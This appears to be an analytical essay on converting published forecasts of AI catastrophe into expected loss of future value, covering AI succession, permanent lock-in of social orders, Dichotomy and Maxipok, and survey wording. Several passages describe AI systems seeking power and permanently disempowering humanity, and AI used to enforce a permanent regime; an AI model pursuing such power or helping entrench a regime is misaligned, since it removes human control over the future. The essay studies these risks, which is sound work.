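Accepting a future is also different from consenting to it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, calls this attitude a "silent consensus" in the industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because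 they think it is good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

Even sincere enthusiasm may be weak evidence that succession would be good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideas which relieve the pain will spread whether or not they are true. People who help build a dangerous technology can feel better if they decide that replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. One reader replied that this explains too much, since a comforting belief can also be true and people can reach it by good reasoning. The reply is right about whether AI successors would be valuable. But if a vote on succession is supposed to show that people have judged the successors well,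 it matters whether fear of the alternative led them to vote that way.

Kulveit also gives reasons against succession that don't depend on anyone's psychology. People understand consciousness and value so poorly that replacing humanity might destroy things they haven't yet learned to recognize. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so Kulveit expects succession would require force or trickery.

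## How much is lost if a bad social order becomes permanent?

If people used obedient AI systems to make a bad social order permanent, everyone might survive and humans would still be in charge. The share of future value lost could be almost any number, depending on which rulers, laws or values became permanent.

A permanent world dictator could create anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted, as MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a reason to expect something near the worse end. People who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. The regime needn't look oppressive, though. If rulers could design the preferences of AI systems and children, the population would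 sincerely support them, and nobody would have to watch for rebels.

The table gives some invented values for permanent social orders, measured against the reference value of 0.10 from MacAskill's example.

| What becomes permanent | Value | Loss share |
|---|---|---|
| A regime that keeps vast numbers of beings in agony | −0.05 | 150% |
| A dictatorship with no interest in anyone's welfare | 0.005 | 95% |
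| A pleasant society that achieves half of what people could have expected | 0.05 | 50% |
| A just constitution that protects later reforms | 0.14 | −40% |

Suppose a forecaster gives lock-in a 20% chance this century and thinks that, if it happens, these four outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The average loss share is 15% + 28.5% + 20% − 8% = 55.5%, so the expected loss is about 11%. With a threshold of 90%, only the agony and the uncaring dictatorship are existential catastrophes, and their combined probability is 8%.

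### A narrow target

The pleasant society is the hardest of these to value. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one they call "common-sense utopia". It has a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They belong to many different cultures, bargain instead of fighting, and have restored the Earth to a natural paradise. Animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

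This sounds close to ideal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single mistake could cost such a society most of its potential value, and that the people living in it might never notice. On many questions there may be no safe choice, because opposite answers could each be disastrous:

| Question | One possible error | The opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| How should people treat digital beings? | People own them as software, and their lives are far worse than they could have been | They get the vote, soon outnumber humans, and human values disappear |
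| What makes a life go well? | Blissful minds with no freedom or friendship fill the universe | People lead rich, varied lives, but only pleasure matters and they produce little of it |
| How many beings should there be? | A small, very happy population leaves most of the universe empty | There are vast numbers of beings whose lives are too short or too poor to add value |
| Who should own space? | Whoever gets there first takes it, so a few groups own nearly everything | Everyone gets an equal share, and many people waste theirs or use it to do harm |

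Which of these are errors depends on which moral view is correct. The list could be much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention societies that ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, use up their resources too quickly, or lock in their values before thinking them through.

This argument has some historical support. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies that accepted evils such as slavery, brutal punishment or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being.

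They use a simple model to show how one flaw could matter so much. In the model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but its value is only 0.02.

With five factors, the average value of a future is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a best feasible future would score about 0.48, which is the model's 99.9th percentile. But their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. The average future is about 7% as good as the best feasible one if that scores 0.48, and about 5% if it scores 0.64.

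If the reference is the best feasible future, and that future scores 0.64, about 86% of the futures in this model lose at least 90% of its value and more than 99% lose at least half. By this measure, most futures in which humanity survives would be existential catastrophes. If the reference is instead the average future in which humanity survives, 32% of futures lose at least 90% of its value and 60% lose at least half.

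These percentages depend heavily on how many factors the model includes and whether they are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also make good decisions about space. If all five factors had the same score in any given future, the average future would be about 17% as valuable as the best feasible one, and 63% of futures would lose at least 90% of that value. With only two independent factors, the average future would be about 25% as valuable as the best.

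The model also leaves out people's efforts to make the future good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against concluding that the expected value of the future is barely above zero just because few possible futures are close to the best. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. MacAskill's estimate that futures in which humanity survives will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones therefore also depends on the premise that people probably won't aim successfully at the best futures. Lock-in could make that premise true by stopping people from correcting their aim.

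### Dichotomy and Maxipok

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who expect superintelligent AI believe that everything depends on whether developers can make AI systems share human goals. They think humanity will permanently lose power if developers fail, and that AI will solve all the other problems if developers succeed.

This is a version of Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. Dichotomy would make forecasts much easier to compare. Nearly every loss share would be near 0% or near 100%, so the expected loss would be roughly the probability of a catastrophe, and forecasters wouldn't have to argue about how bad each outcome was.

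It would also support Maxipok, a rule of thumb proposed by Bostrom. Maxipok advises people who want to do the most good impartially to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In that case, improving an already good future gains little, and the main way to help is to make the bad futures less likely.

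The product model has a narrow target but doesn't support Dichotomy. Most of its futures are close to worthless, and only about 0.03% are at least 90% as good as the best feasible future. But the approximately 14% that are between 10% and 90% as good contribute about 64% of the total expected value, so someone who accepts the model has good reason to care about differences among them.

MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all.

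### Would good societies keep improving?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would move closer to the best possible course over time. On this view, a society that can achieve 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this process to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

An argument from wealth supports this. Suppose people get less satisfaction from each extra unit of resources they spend on themselves, but the same satisfaction from each extra unit they spend on doing good. If the satisfaction from spending *x* on oneself is the natural logarithm of *x*, the next unit adds about 1/*x*. If each unit spent on doing good adds only 0.001, a person would spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on doing good. Someone with a billion units would therefore spend 99.9999% of them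 on doing good, despite caring little about morality.

But some selfish desires may never run out. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. One person's wish to be the richest in the world has a limit, but if many people share it, they could spend without limit competing with each other. People who spend their fortunes on moral causes may also choose the wrong ones, such as the endless temples to somebody's favourite god that MacAskill and Assadi imagine.

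A dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if moral knowledge were certain to change the dictator's behaviour, the dictator could avoid acquiring it. One reader of the paper replied that people who sincerely want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share evidence. That is plausible for people who keep listening to each other, but a lock-in can give power to people who won't listen.

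### Is there a limit to how good a future can be?

If value has a low upper limit, almost any thriving civilization might come close to it. This fits common intuitions, since few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

The limit would have to be in a narrow range, though. If it were too high, most surviving futures would fall far short of it. If it were too low, the world might already be close to it, and there would be little left to gain in the long-term future.

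A larger problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A future with ten times as many such beings seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, some bad futures can be far worse than others, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter more than preventing extinction.

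Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star comes close to the upper limit on value. There are about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them to create suffering could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make the expected value of human survival negative. Someone who accepts this must reject Maxipok, because extinction would be better in expectation than survival.

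The limit might also make no practical difference. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost straight, so twice as much good from humanity would still add about twice as much value.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

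Even without a limit, Dichotomy might hold if a few ways of using resources were vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best one "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that filled the universe with valorium would be enormously valuable, and almost any other would be close to worthless by comparison. In their precise version of this claim, typical worthwhile uses of resources produce less than a thousandth as much value as the best ones.

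The evidence is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly.

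MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years that are as good throughout as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best moments. Most people probably would prefer the ten good years, but they have never had the best possible experience and may be bad at imagining it. Human brains did not evolve for happiness, so other kinds of mind might be capable of far more happiness.

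MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this claim. In his essay with Moorhouse, MacAskill accepts a weaker version, that the best uses of resources are probably much better than almost all others. Even the stronger version wouldn't be enough to establish Dichotomy, because different groups could use their resources in different ways.

### A divided universe

Suppose a group that makes valorium controls 30% of the galaxies, and the other groups produce almost nothing of value. The future would be about 30% as good as it could be. Every value between 0% and 100% is possible, and a small change in how people divide up space makes a small change in value. The same applies within a group, or to one person who spends part of a fortune on doing good and the rest on a bigger palace.

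This seems to answer all three defences, except that if value has a low limit, one good group might bring the whole future close to that limit. That would work only if the other groups did little harm.

One reader argued that division could have the opposite effect. If a vast number of groups shared the universe, the good and bad ones would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally valuable. The priority would then be to survive until the division. This is right if the mix of groups is the same in every future. If one ideology is much more powerful than the others when people divide up space, the average will depend on that ideology.

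MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which no futures have middling value, and a 50% chance to one on which 60% of them do. That person should expect 30% of futures to have middling value, which is too many for Dichotomy to be true. They admit that the argument could fail if the first theory also implied that much more was at stake.

### Are most bad lock-ins already catastrophes?

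One commenter found Dichotomy implausible in this strong form and proposed a weaker one. In the weaker version, most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. These lock-ins would therefore already count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would try to prevent them. The commenter accepted some exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a good civilization and a worthless one.

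The commenter also objected to calling Maxipok false, because a rule of thumb is useful if it gives good advice more often than the alternatives, even if it sometimes fails. Another reader thought Maxipok would be easier for governments to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it.

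If the weaker claim is right, forecasters could give most bad lock-ins a loss share above 90% without much error. But nobody has shown that most lock-ins are that bad, and the list of single errors gives only indirect support. The list compares a flawed society with an ideal one, whereas the commenter compares a future with a lock-in to the same future without it. If people would probably have made a similar mistake anyway, making it permanent loses much less value.

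### Existential impact and trajectory impact

A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* separates two ways in which an action can change the value of the future. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and *K* the average value of the future if no catastrophe occurs. Let *P*′ and *K*′ be the same quantities with the action. Then:

change in expected value = (*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

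MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the existential impact. It measures the effect of making catastrophe more or less likely. The second term, the trajectory impact, measures the effect of making the surviving futures better or worse.

The strong world government in the earlier example removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilization 5% less valuable forever. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, a loss of about 4%, but only the existential impact counts under Maxipok.

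If the risk of extinction were 5%, the benefit and the cost would be equal, and above 5% the world government would be the better choice. The answer also depends on whether the government lasts forever. If its harm had only a 20% chance of being permanent, and otherwise faded quickly, the expected cost would be 20% × 5% = 1%, equal to the original benefit.

The formula treats every catastrophe as a total loss, so its result can depend on the catastrophe threshold. Suppose an action removes a 10% chance of a dictatorship with a loss share of 85%, in a world that is otherwise worth 1. With a threshold of 90%, the dictatorship isn't a catastrophe, and the action has a trajectory impact of 0.085. With a threshold of 50%, it is a catastrophe, and the action has an existential impact of 0.10. The true gain in both cases is the probability times the loss share, or 0.085, which doesn't depend on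 a threshold.

### Could AI make a social order permanent?

Every government in history has eventually changed or fallen. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can, would make much longer stability possible. It concludes that AGI could preserve detailed values perfectly, and that institutions built on AGI could pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

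Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world might keep its constitution forever. It could train an AI system whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and give that system control of the army and police. Copies of the system in many places would protect it against accidents and attacks. Because AI systems can change as they learn, the government could also reload the original from time to time and have it check that later versions still had the same goal. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

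Individual rulers could last too. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he might have lived indefinitely and filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. People might also choose to make their own beliefs unshakeable, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or party.

A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If its leaders could secure power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent regime.

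These arguments are about technology that doesn't yet exist. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, counted lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the case in more depth, but they argue that lock-in would be feasible, and a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is.

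One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* doubted that an AI system's values would stay fixed even if nobody changed its goals. As it learned about the world, its concepts might shift, and a word such as "freedom" in its constitution could come to mean something else. Reloading the original system would help, but it would then have to judge situations its makers had never imagined.

A regime could last far longer than any in history and still destroy only a small share of future value, because small chances of change add up over very long periods. Suppose a regime has a one-in-a-million chance of falling each year. It would last a million years on average, which is 0.1% of a billion-year future. If life under the regime had no value, its fall restored everything, and every year mattered equally, about 0.1% of future value would be lost. With a one-in-a-billion chance each year, the regime would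 take up about 63% of the future on average.

But a regime's effects could outlast it. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever an invader wanted. If so, the groups that first settled them could keep them indefinitely, and a regime that lasted only 50 years could decide which groups those were.

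MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain it is, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If the future were now equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, a fall of a third would mean that the odds had moved to about 79% for one outcome and 21% for the other by the end of the century. The estimate is a personal judgment, and it includes changes that make a good future more likely as well as changes that make a bad one more likely.

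Some people argue that the effects of everything except extinction will eventually fade. That would give them little reason to worry about the long-term effects of AI takeover, since it would probably leave a civilization of AI systems. If they think the difference between human and AI rule could last forever, they need to explain why the difference between two human regimes couldn't.

### Grand challenges

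*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a category, "grand challenges", that includes smaller losses. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, where 100% is the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

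A technology that might let a totalitarian regime seize 1% of all resources forever could be a grand challenge, but the loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The definition uses probabilities, so it also covers regimes that people have a slight chance of overthrowing. Even someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply it by counting only the value of those decades.

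Because the standard is so high, the category can leave out some serious risks. Suppose the perfectly moral civilization is worth 1 and surviving futures are worth 0.10 on average. The world government's net loss of 4% is then 0.4% of the standard, so deciding whether to form it is a grand challenge. A 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 0.1% of the standard, which only just qualifies. If surviving futures were worth 0.05 on average, the same risk would be an expected loss of 0.05% and would not qualify, even though it would still mean 80 million expected deaths.

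## What happens when published AI estimates are converted?

To convert a published estimate into an expected loss, a reader needs to know which outcomes it covers, by what date they would have to happen, and what share of the reference value would be lost in each. Forecasters usually name the outcomes and often give a date, but they almost never give the share lost.

### What the estimates ask

Carlsmith's estimate is the easiest to convert because he split it into six steps and published a probability for each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

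| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
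| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers can multiply Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by the share of future value they think disempowerment would lose. The expected loss is 5.4% if they think it would lose everything, and 2.7% if they think it would lose half. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no breakdown. He left out futures in which AI systems give power to the wrong people, so his estimate doesn't cover dictatorships.

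In 2020, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. His estimate covers only futures in which very little of humanity's potential remains, so its loss share is close to 100%. But he didn't divide that probability among outcomes, so a reader who values AI successors more highly than he does can't tell how much of it to revise.

The largest survey of AI researchers combines two outcomes in one question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) and asked some of them for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

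It isn't clear what "similarly" means here. If respondents counted every permanent and thorough loss of power, the 5% may include futures in which people live comfortably. If they counted only disempowerment about as bad as extinction, the loss share is near 100%. But each respondent then had to decide which futures were bad enough, so two who expected the same events could have given different probabilities.

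People who cite the survey sometimes leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, although all three versions of the question also covered disempowerment.

Different random groups received different versions of the question, and small changes in wording had large effects. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%, twice the median when they asked about AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way for AI advances to cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together.

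Grace and colleagues also asked participants to divide 100% among five long-run effects of highly capable AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category should include nearly everything in the direct question, but its mean was lower, at 9%. The median was again 5%, so the gap comes from people with high estimates, who may have lowered them when they also had to assign some probability to good outcomes. The gap gives some support to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the framing of the extinction question.

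These answers are now three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%. If nothing of value replaced humanity, these percentages are also the expected loss of future value from extinction. They exclude takeovers that people survive, so a superforecaster who answered 0.38% could, without contradiction, have given disempowerment a 20% chance.

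Rob Bensinger's survey of people who work on AI safety, *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), came closer to the scale because it asked directly about a drastic loss of the future's value. But "drastic" doesn't specify how much value is lost, and the question doesn't distinguish between outcomes.

One reader compared the results with a poll at a conference around 2008, where people estimated only the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. The two sets of answers might agree if such extinctions made up less than a quarter of all existential risk from AI, which the reader thought unlikely. That share seems more plausible given Greenblatt's later estimate that everyone dies in about a quarter of AI takeovers.

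### The argument of September 2026

In September 2026 these estimates reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and, in a post, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's figure with several others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's percentage is the highest of the three, but it may imply the smallest loss. If "really, really badly" means losing 30% of the reference value on average, the expected loss is 7.5%. Hubinger's figure implies an expected loss of more than 10% if nothing of value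 survives humanity.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports Hinton's 10–20% estimate as a P(doom), a term that doesn't necessarily mean extinction. The article also charts experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030, including 12.8% for harm from false information. Such a disaster could do great damage and still leave the long-term future almost intact, so a percentage that resembles a P(doom) might convert to almost no lost future value.

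Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted by Chivers (2026). Axios quoted his view that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die". Both warnings describe something different from extinction, but someone who read only Chivers's headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, would assume that Christiano had predicted extinction.

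The word "could" can make an estimate ambiguous. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) might mean a more than 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, or a more than 10% chance that it does so. Many people think AI will almost certainly gain this ability but will probably never use it.

| Estimate | Outcomes it covers | Period | Answer |
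|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI destroys nearly all of humanity's potential | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | AI systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
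| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |

### Dates, conditions and averages

Carlsmith's and Hubinger's estimates are both just over 10%, but Carlsmith's covers nearly 50 years and Hubinger's covers 10. Anyone who gives an event a 10% chance within a decade must give it at least a 10% chance by 2100, but an estimate for 2100 doesn't set a minimum for the next decade, because all the risk might come after 2050.

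Extending an estimate to a longer period requires another forecast. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per decade from 2026, the chance by 2100 would be about 54%. If nearly all the danger came in the few years when people first built superintelligence, the chance by 2100 might be 11%. Both are consistent with an estimate of 10% for the first decade. It is better to ask every forecaster about the same date, or about several dates.

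A forecast's end date limits when the event can happen, not how long its effects last. A takeover in 2050 counts in full in a forecast that runs to 2100, even if most of the lost value would have come millions of years later.

Some estimates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% chance on that assumption and gives such machines an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. If extinction could happen only after they arrived, and would happen soon afterward if it happened at all, its unconditional chance by 2100 is 4%.

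Group estimates raise a further problem because an expected loss is an average, not a median. With a loss share of 95%, the researchers' median estimate of 5% becomes an expected loss of 4.8%, while their mean of 16.2% becomes 15.4%. The choice between median and mean therefore affects the result more here than most disagreements about the loss share.

Each respondent's answers also need to be converted into an expected loss before they are averaged. Suppose one researcher gives disempowerment a 2% chance and a loss share of 20%, and another gives it 30% and 100%. Their expected losses are 0.4% and 30%, which average 15.2%. Averaging the probabilities and loss shares separately would instead give 16% × 60% = 9.6%. This understates the average expected loss because the researcher who thinks disempowerment is more likely also thinks it would be worse.

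### What a threshold probability leaves open

Suppose a forecaster reports only the probability *p* of an existential catastrophe and the catastrophe threshold *t*. Suppose also that every future loses between 0% and 100% of the reference value. Catastrophes then lose between *t* and 100%, and all other futures lose between 0% and *t*.

The expected loss is lowest if every catastrophe barely qualifies and no other future loses anything. It is highest if every catastrophe loses everything and all the other futures just fail to qualify:

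*p* × *t* ≤ expected loss ≤ *p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a threshold of 50%, the lower limit is 10% × 50% = 5% and the upper limit is 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%. With a threshold of 90%, the limits are 9% and 91%.

The stricter threshold narrows the catastrophes' contribution to expected loss from 5–10 percentage points to 9–10, but it widens the range for the other 90% of futures, which can each lose up to 90% of their value. Even a forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could have an expected loss anywhere from 0.9% to 90.1%.

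How realistic the upper limit is depends on what the loss is measured against. If the reference is the best feasible future, an ordinary future in which humanity survives might well lose 90% of the value, as in MacAskill's example. If loss is instead measured against the value expected when none of the listed catastrophes occurs, futures without a listed catastrophe lose nothing on average. The expected loss would then be near the upper limit only if milder listed outcomes, such as comfortable disempowerment, were almost certain.

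Dichotomy would greatly narrow the range. If every future lost either at most 5% or at least 95%, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply an expected loss between 9.5% and 14.5%. MacAskill and Assadi's objections to Dichotomy are therefore also reasons not to treat a P(doom) as an expected loss.

Carlsmith's steps allow much tighter limits without Dichotomy, because they concern one outcome, disempowerment, that he is 95% sure would be a catastrophe. Applying the formula to that 95% and multiplying by its 5.4% chance of happening gives an expected loss between 2.6% and 5.3% with a threshold of 50%, and between 4.6% and 5.4% with a threshold of 90%. These limits cover only the loss from AI systems that seek power by 2070.

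### A full conversion

Here is a complete forecast for 2100 with invented numbers. Losses are measured against the value expected if none of the three catastrophes occurs, so the last group of futures loses nothing on average, though some of them may go badly.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss share | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without successors | 4% | 100% | 4.0% |
| AI succession | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
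| Permanent human dictatorship | 6% | 90% | 5.4% |
| None of these | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 18.9% |

The outcomes must not overlap, but strictly, a worthless AI civilization that had killed everyone would count as both succession and extinction without successors. This forecast therefore counts every future run by AI systems as succession, whether or not the systems have any value and whether or not people survive. The first row covers only futures in which everyone dies and no AI civilization follows. The loss share for succession then reflects the chance that the successors are worthless.

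This also means that 4% isn't the total chance of human extinction. If a quarter of the successions kill everyone, the total is 4% + 2.5% = 6.5%.

Now keep every probability fixed and change only the judgments of value:

| Loss shares | Expected loss | Chance of existential catastrophe, 50% threshold | Chance of existential catastrophe, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18.9% | 20% | 14% |
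| Succession loses 50% | 14.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Succession loses nothing | 9.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Succession is a gain of 50% | 4.4% | 10% | 4% |
| Succession loses 95%, dictatorship loses 150% | 22.5% | 20% | 20% |

Reducing the share of future value lost in a succession from 95% to 50% has the same effect on the total as cutting the probability of succession from 10% to about 5.3%. A philosophical disagreement about AI successors can therefore matter as much as a large disagreement about whether AI systems will take over.

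The loss share assigned to succession also affects which outcome looks most serious. With the original loss shares, succession accounts for half of the total expected loss. If succession's loss share is below 54%, dictatorship contributes more, even though it is less likely. If that loss share is zero, dictatorship accounts for 5.4 of the remaining 9.4 points, and preventing AI takeover no longer reduces the expected loss.

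The expected loss falls steadily as the successors' world improves, but the chance of an existential catastrophe changes more abruptly. With a threshold of 50%, that chance drops from 20% to 10% when the loss share of succession falls to 50%, and further improvement does not change it.

When succession is a gain, it offsets other losses. If the successors' world were 94% better than the reference, the total would be zero, even with a 4% chance of extinction without successors and a 6% chance of permanent dictatorship. A forecaster who thought no catastrophe could happen could also have a total of zero, so only the separate rows show the difference between these forecasts.

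A dictatorship worse than extinction has the opposite effect. If the regime keeps vast numbers of beings in agony, for example, its loss share might be 150%. It would then contribute 9 points, more than twice as much as extinction.

Rare outcomes worse than extinction could matter even more. If nine in ten of the dictatorships lose 90% and the tenth loses 1,000%, the worst kind has a probability of only 0.6% but adds 6 points to the expected loss, again more than extinction adds. If succession loses 95%, the total rises to about 24.4%. The limits of 9% and 91% no longer apply, because they hold only if no outcome is worse than extinction or better than the reference.

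### What forecasters should publish

Forecasters should describe outcomes that don't overlap and publish a probability and a loss share for each, using the same date for all the probabilities. They should also state the reference value and any conditions, and separately give the total chance of human extinction and the expected deaths. Readers who disagree about value can then replace the loss shares and keep the probabilities.

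*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) offers a partial conversion. It uses the past frequency of comparable events, such as one species driving another to extinction, to suggest starting points for forecasts. Its averages range from about 0.03% to 4% for human extinction by 2070 from AI more capable than humans, and from about 16% to 26% for AI control of the resources that humans now have. Freitas-Groff expected existential risk to fall somewhere between the two, and noted that AI control could in theory increase human potential.

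The figures for control are mostly expected shares of resources, not probabilities of takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AI systems take everything, or a certainty that they take a fifth. If value is proportional to resources and AI systems waste 95% of what they control, the expected loss is 19% either way. But if humanity could achieve nearly everything worthwhile with four-fifths of the resources, losing a fifth for certain would hardly matter. Forecasts of AI control therefore need to give the chance of a takeover separately from its extent.

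A similar confusion arose with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts. Participants predicted what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and their average prediction was 23%. This is an estimate of how experts will answer, not of how likely the scenario is. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported this as an ordinary probability and changed the wording after readers objected.

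One objection to publishing loss shares is that they make guesses look precise. Scribner quotes Hinton saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Carlsmith reported that low and high values for his steps produced totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. Multiplying such estimates by an uncertain loss share adds more uncertainty.

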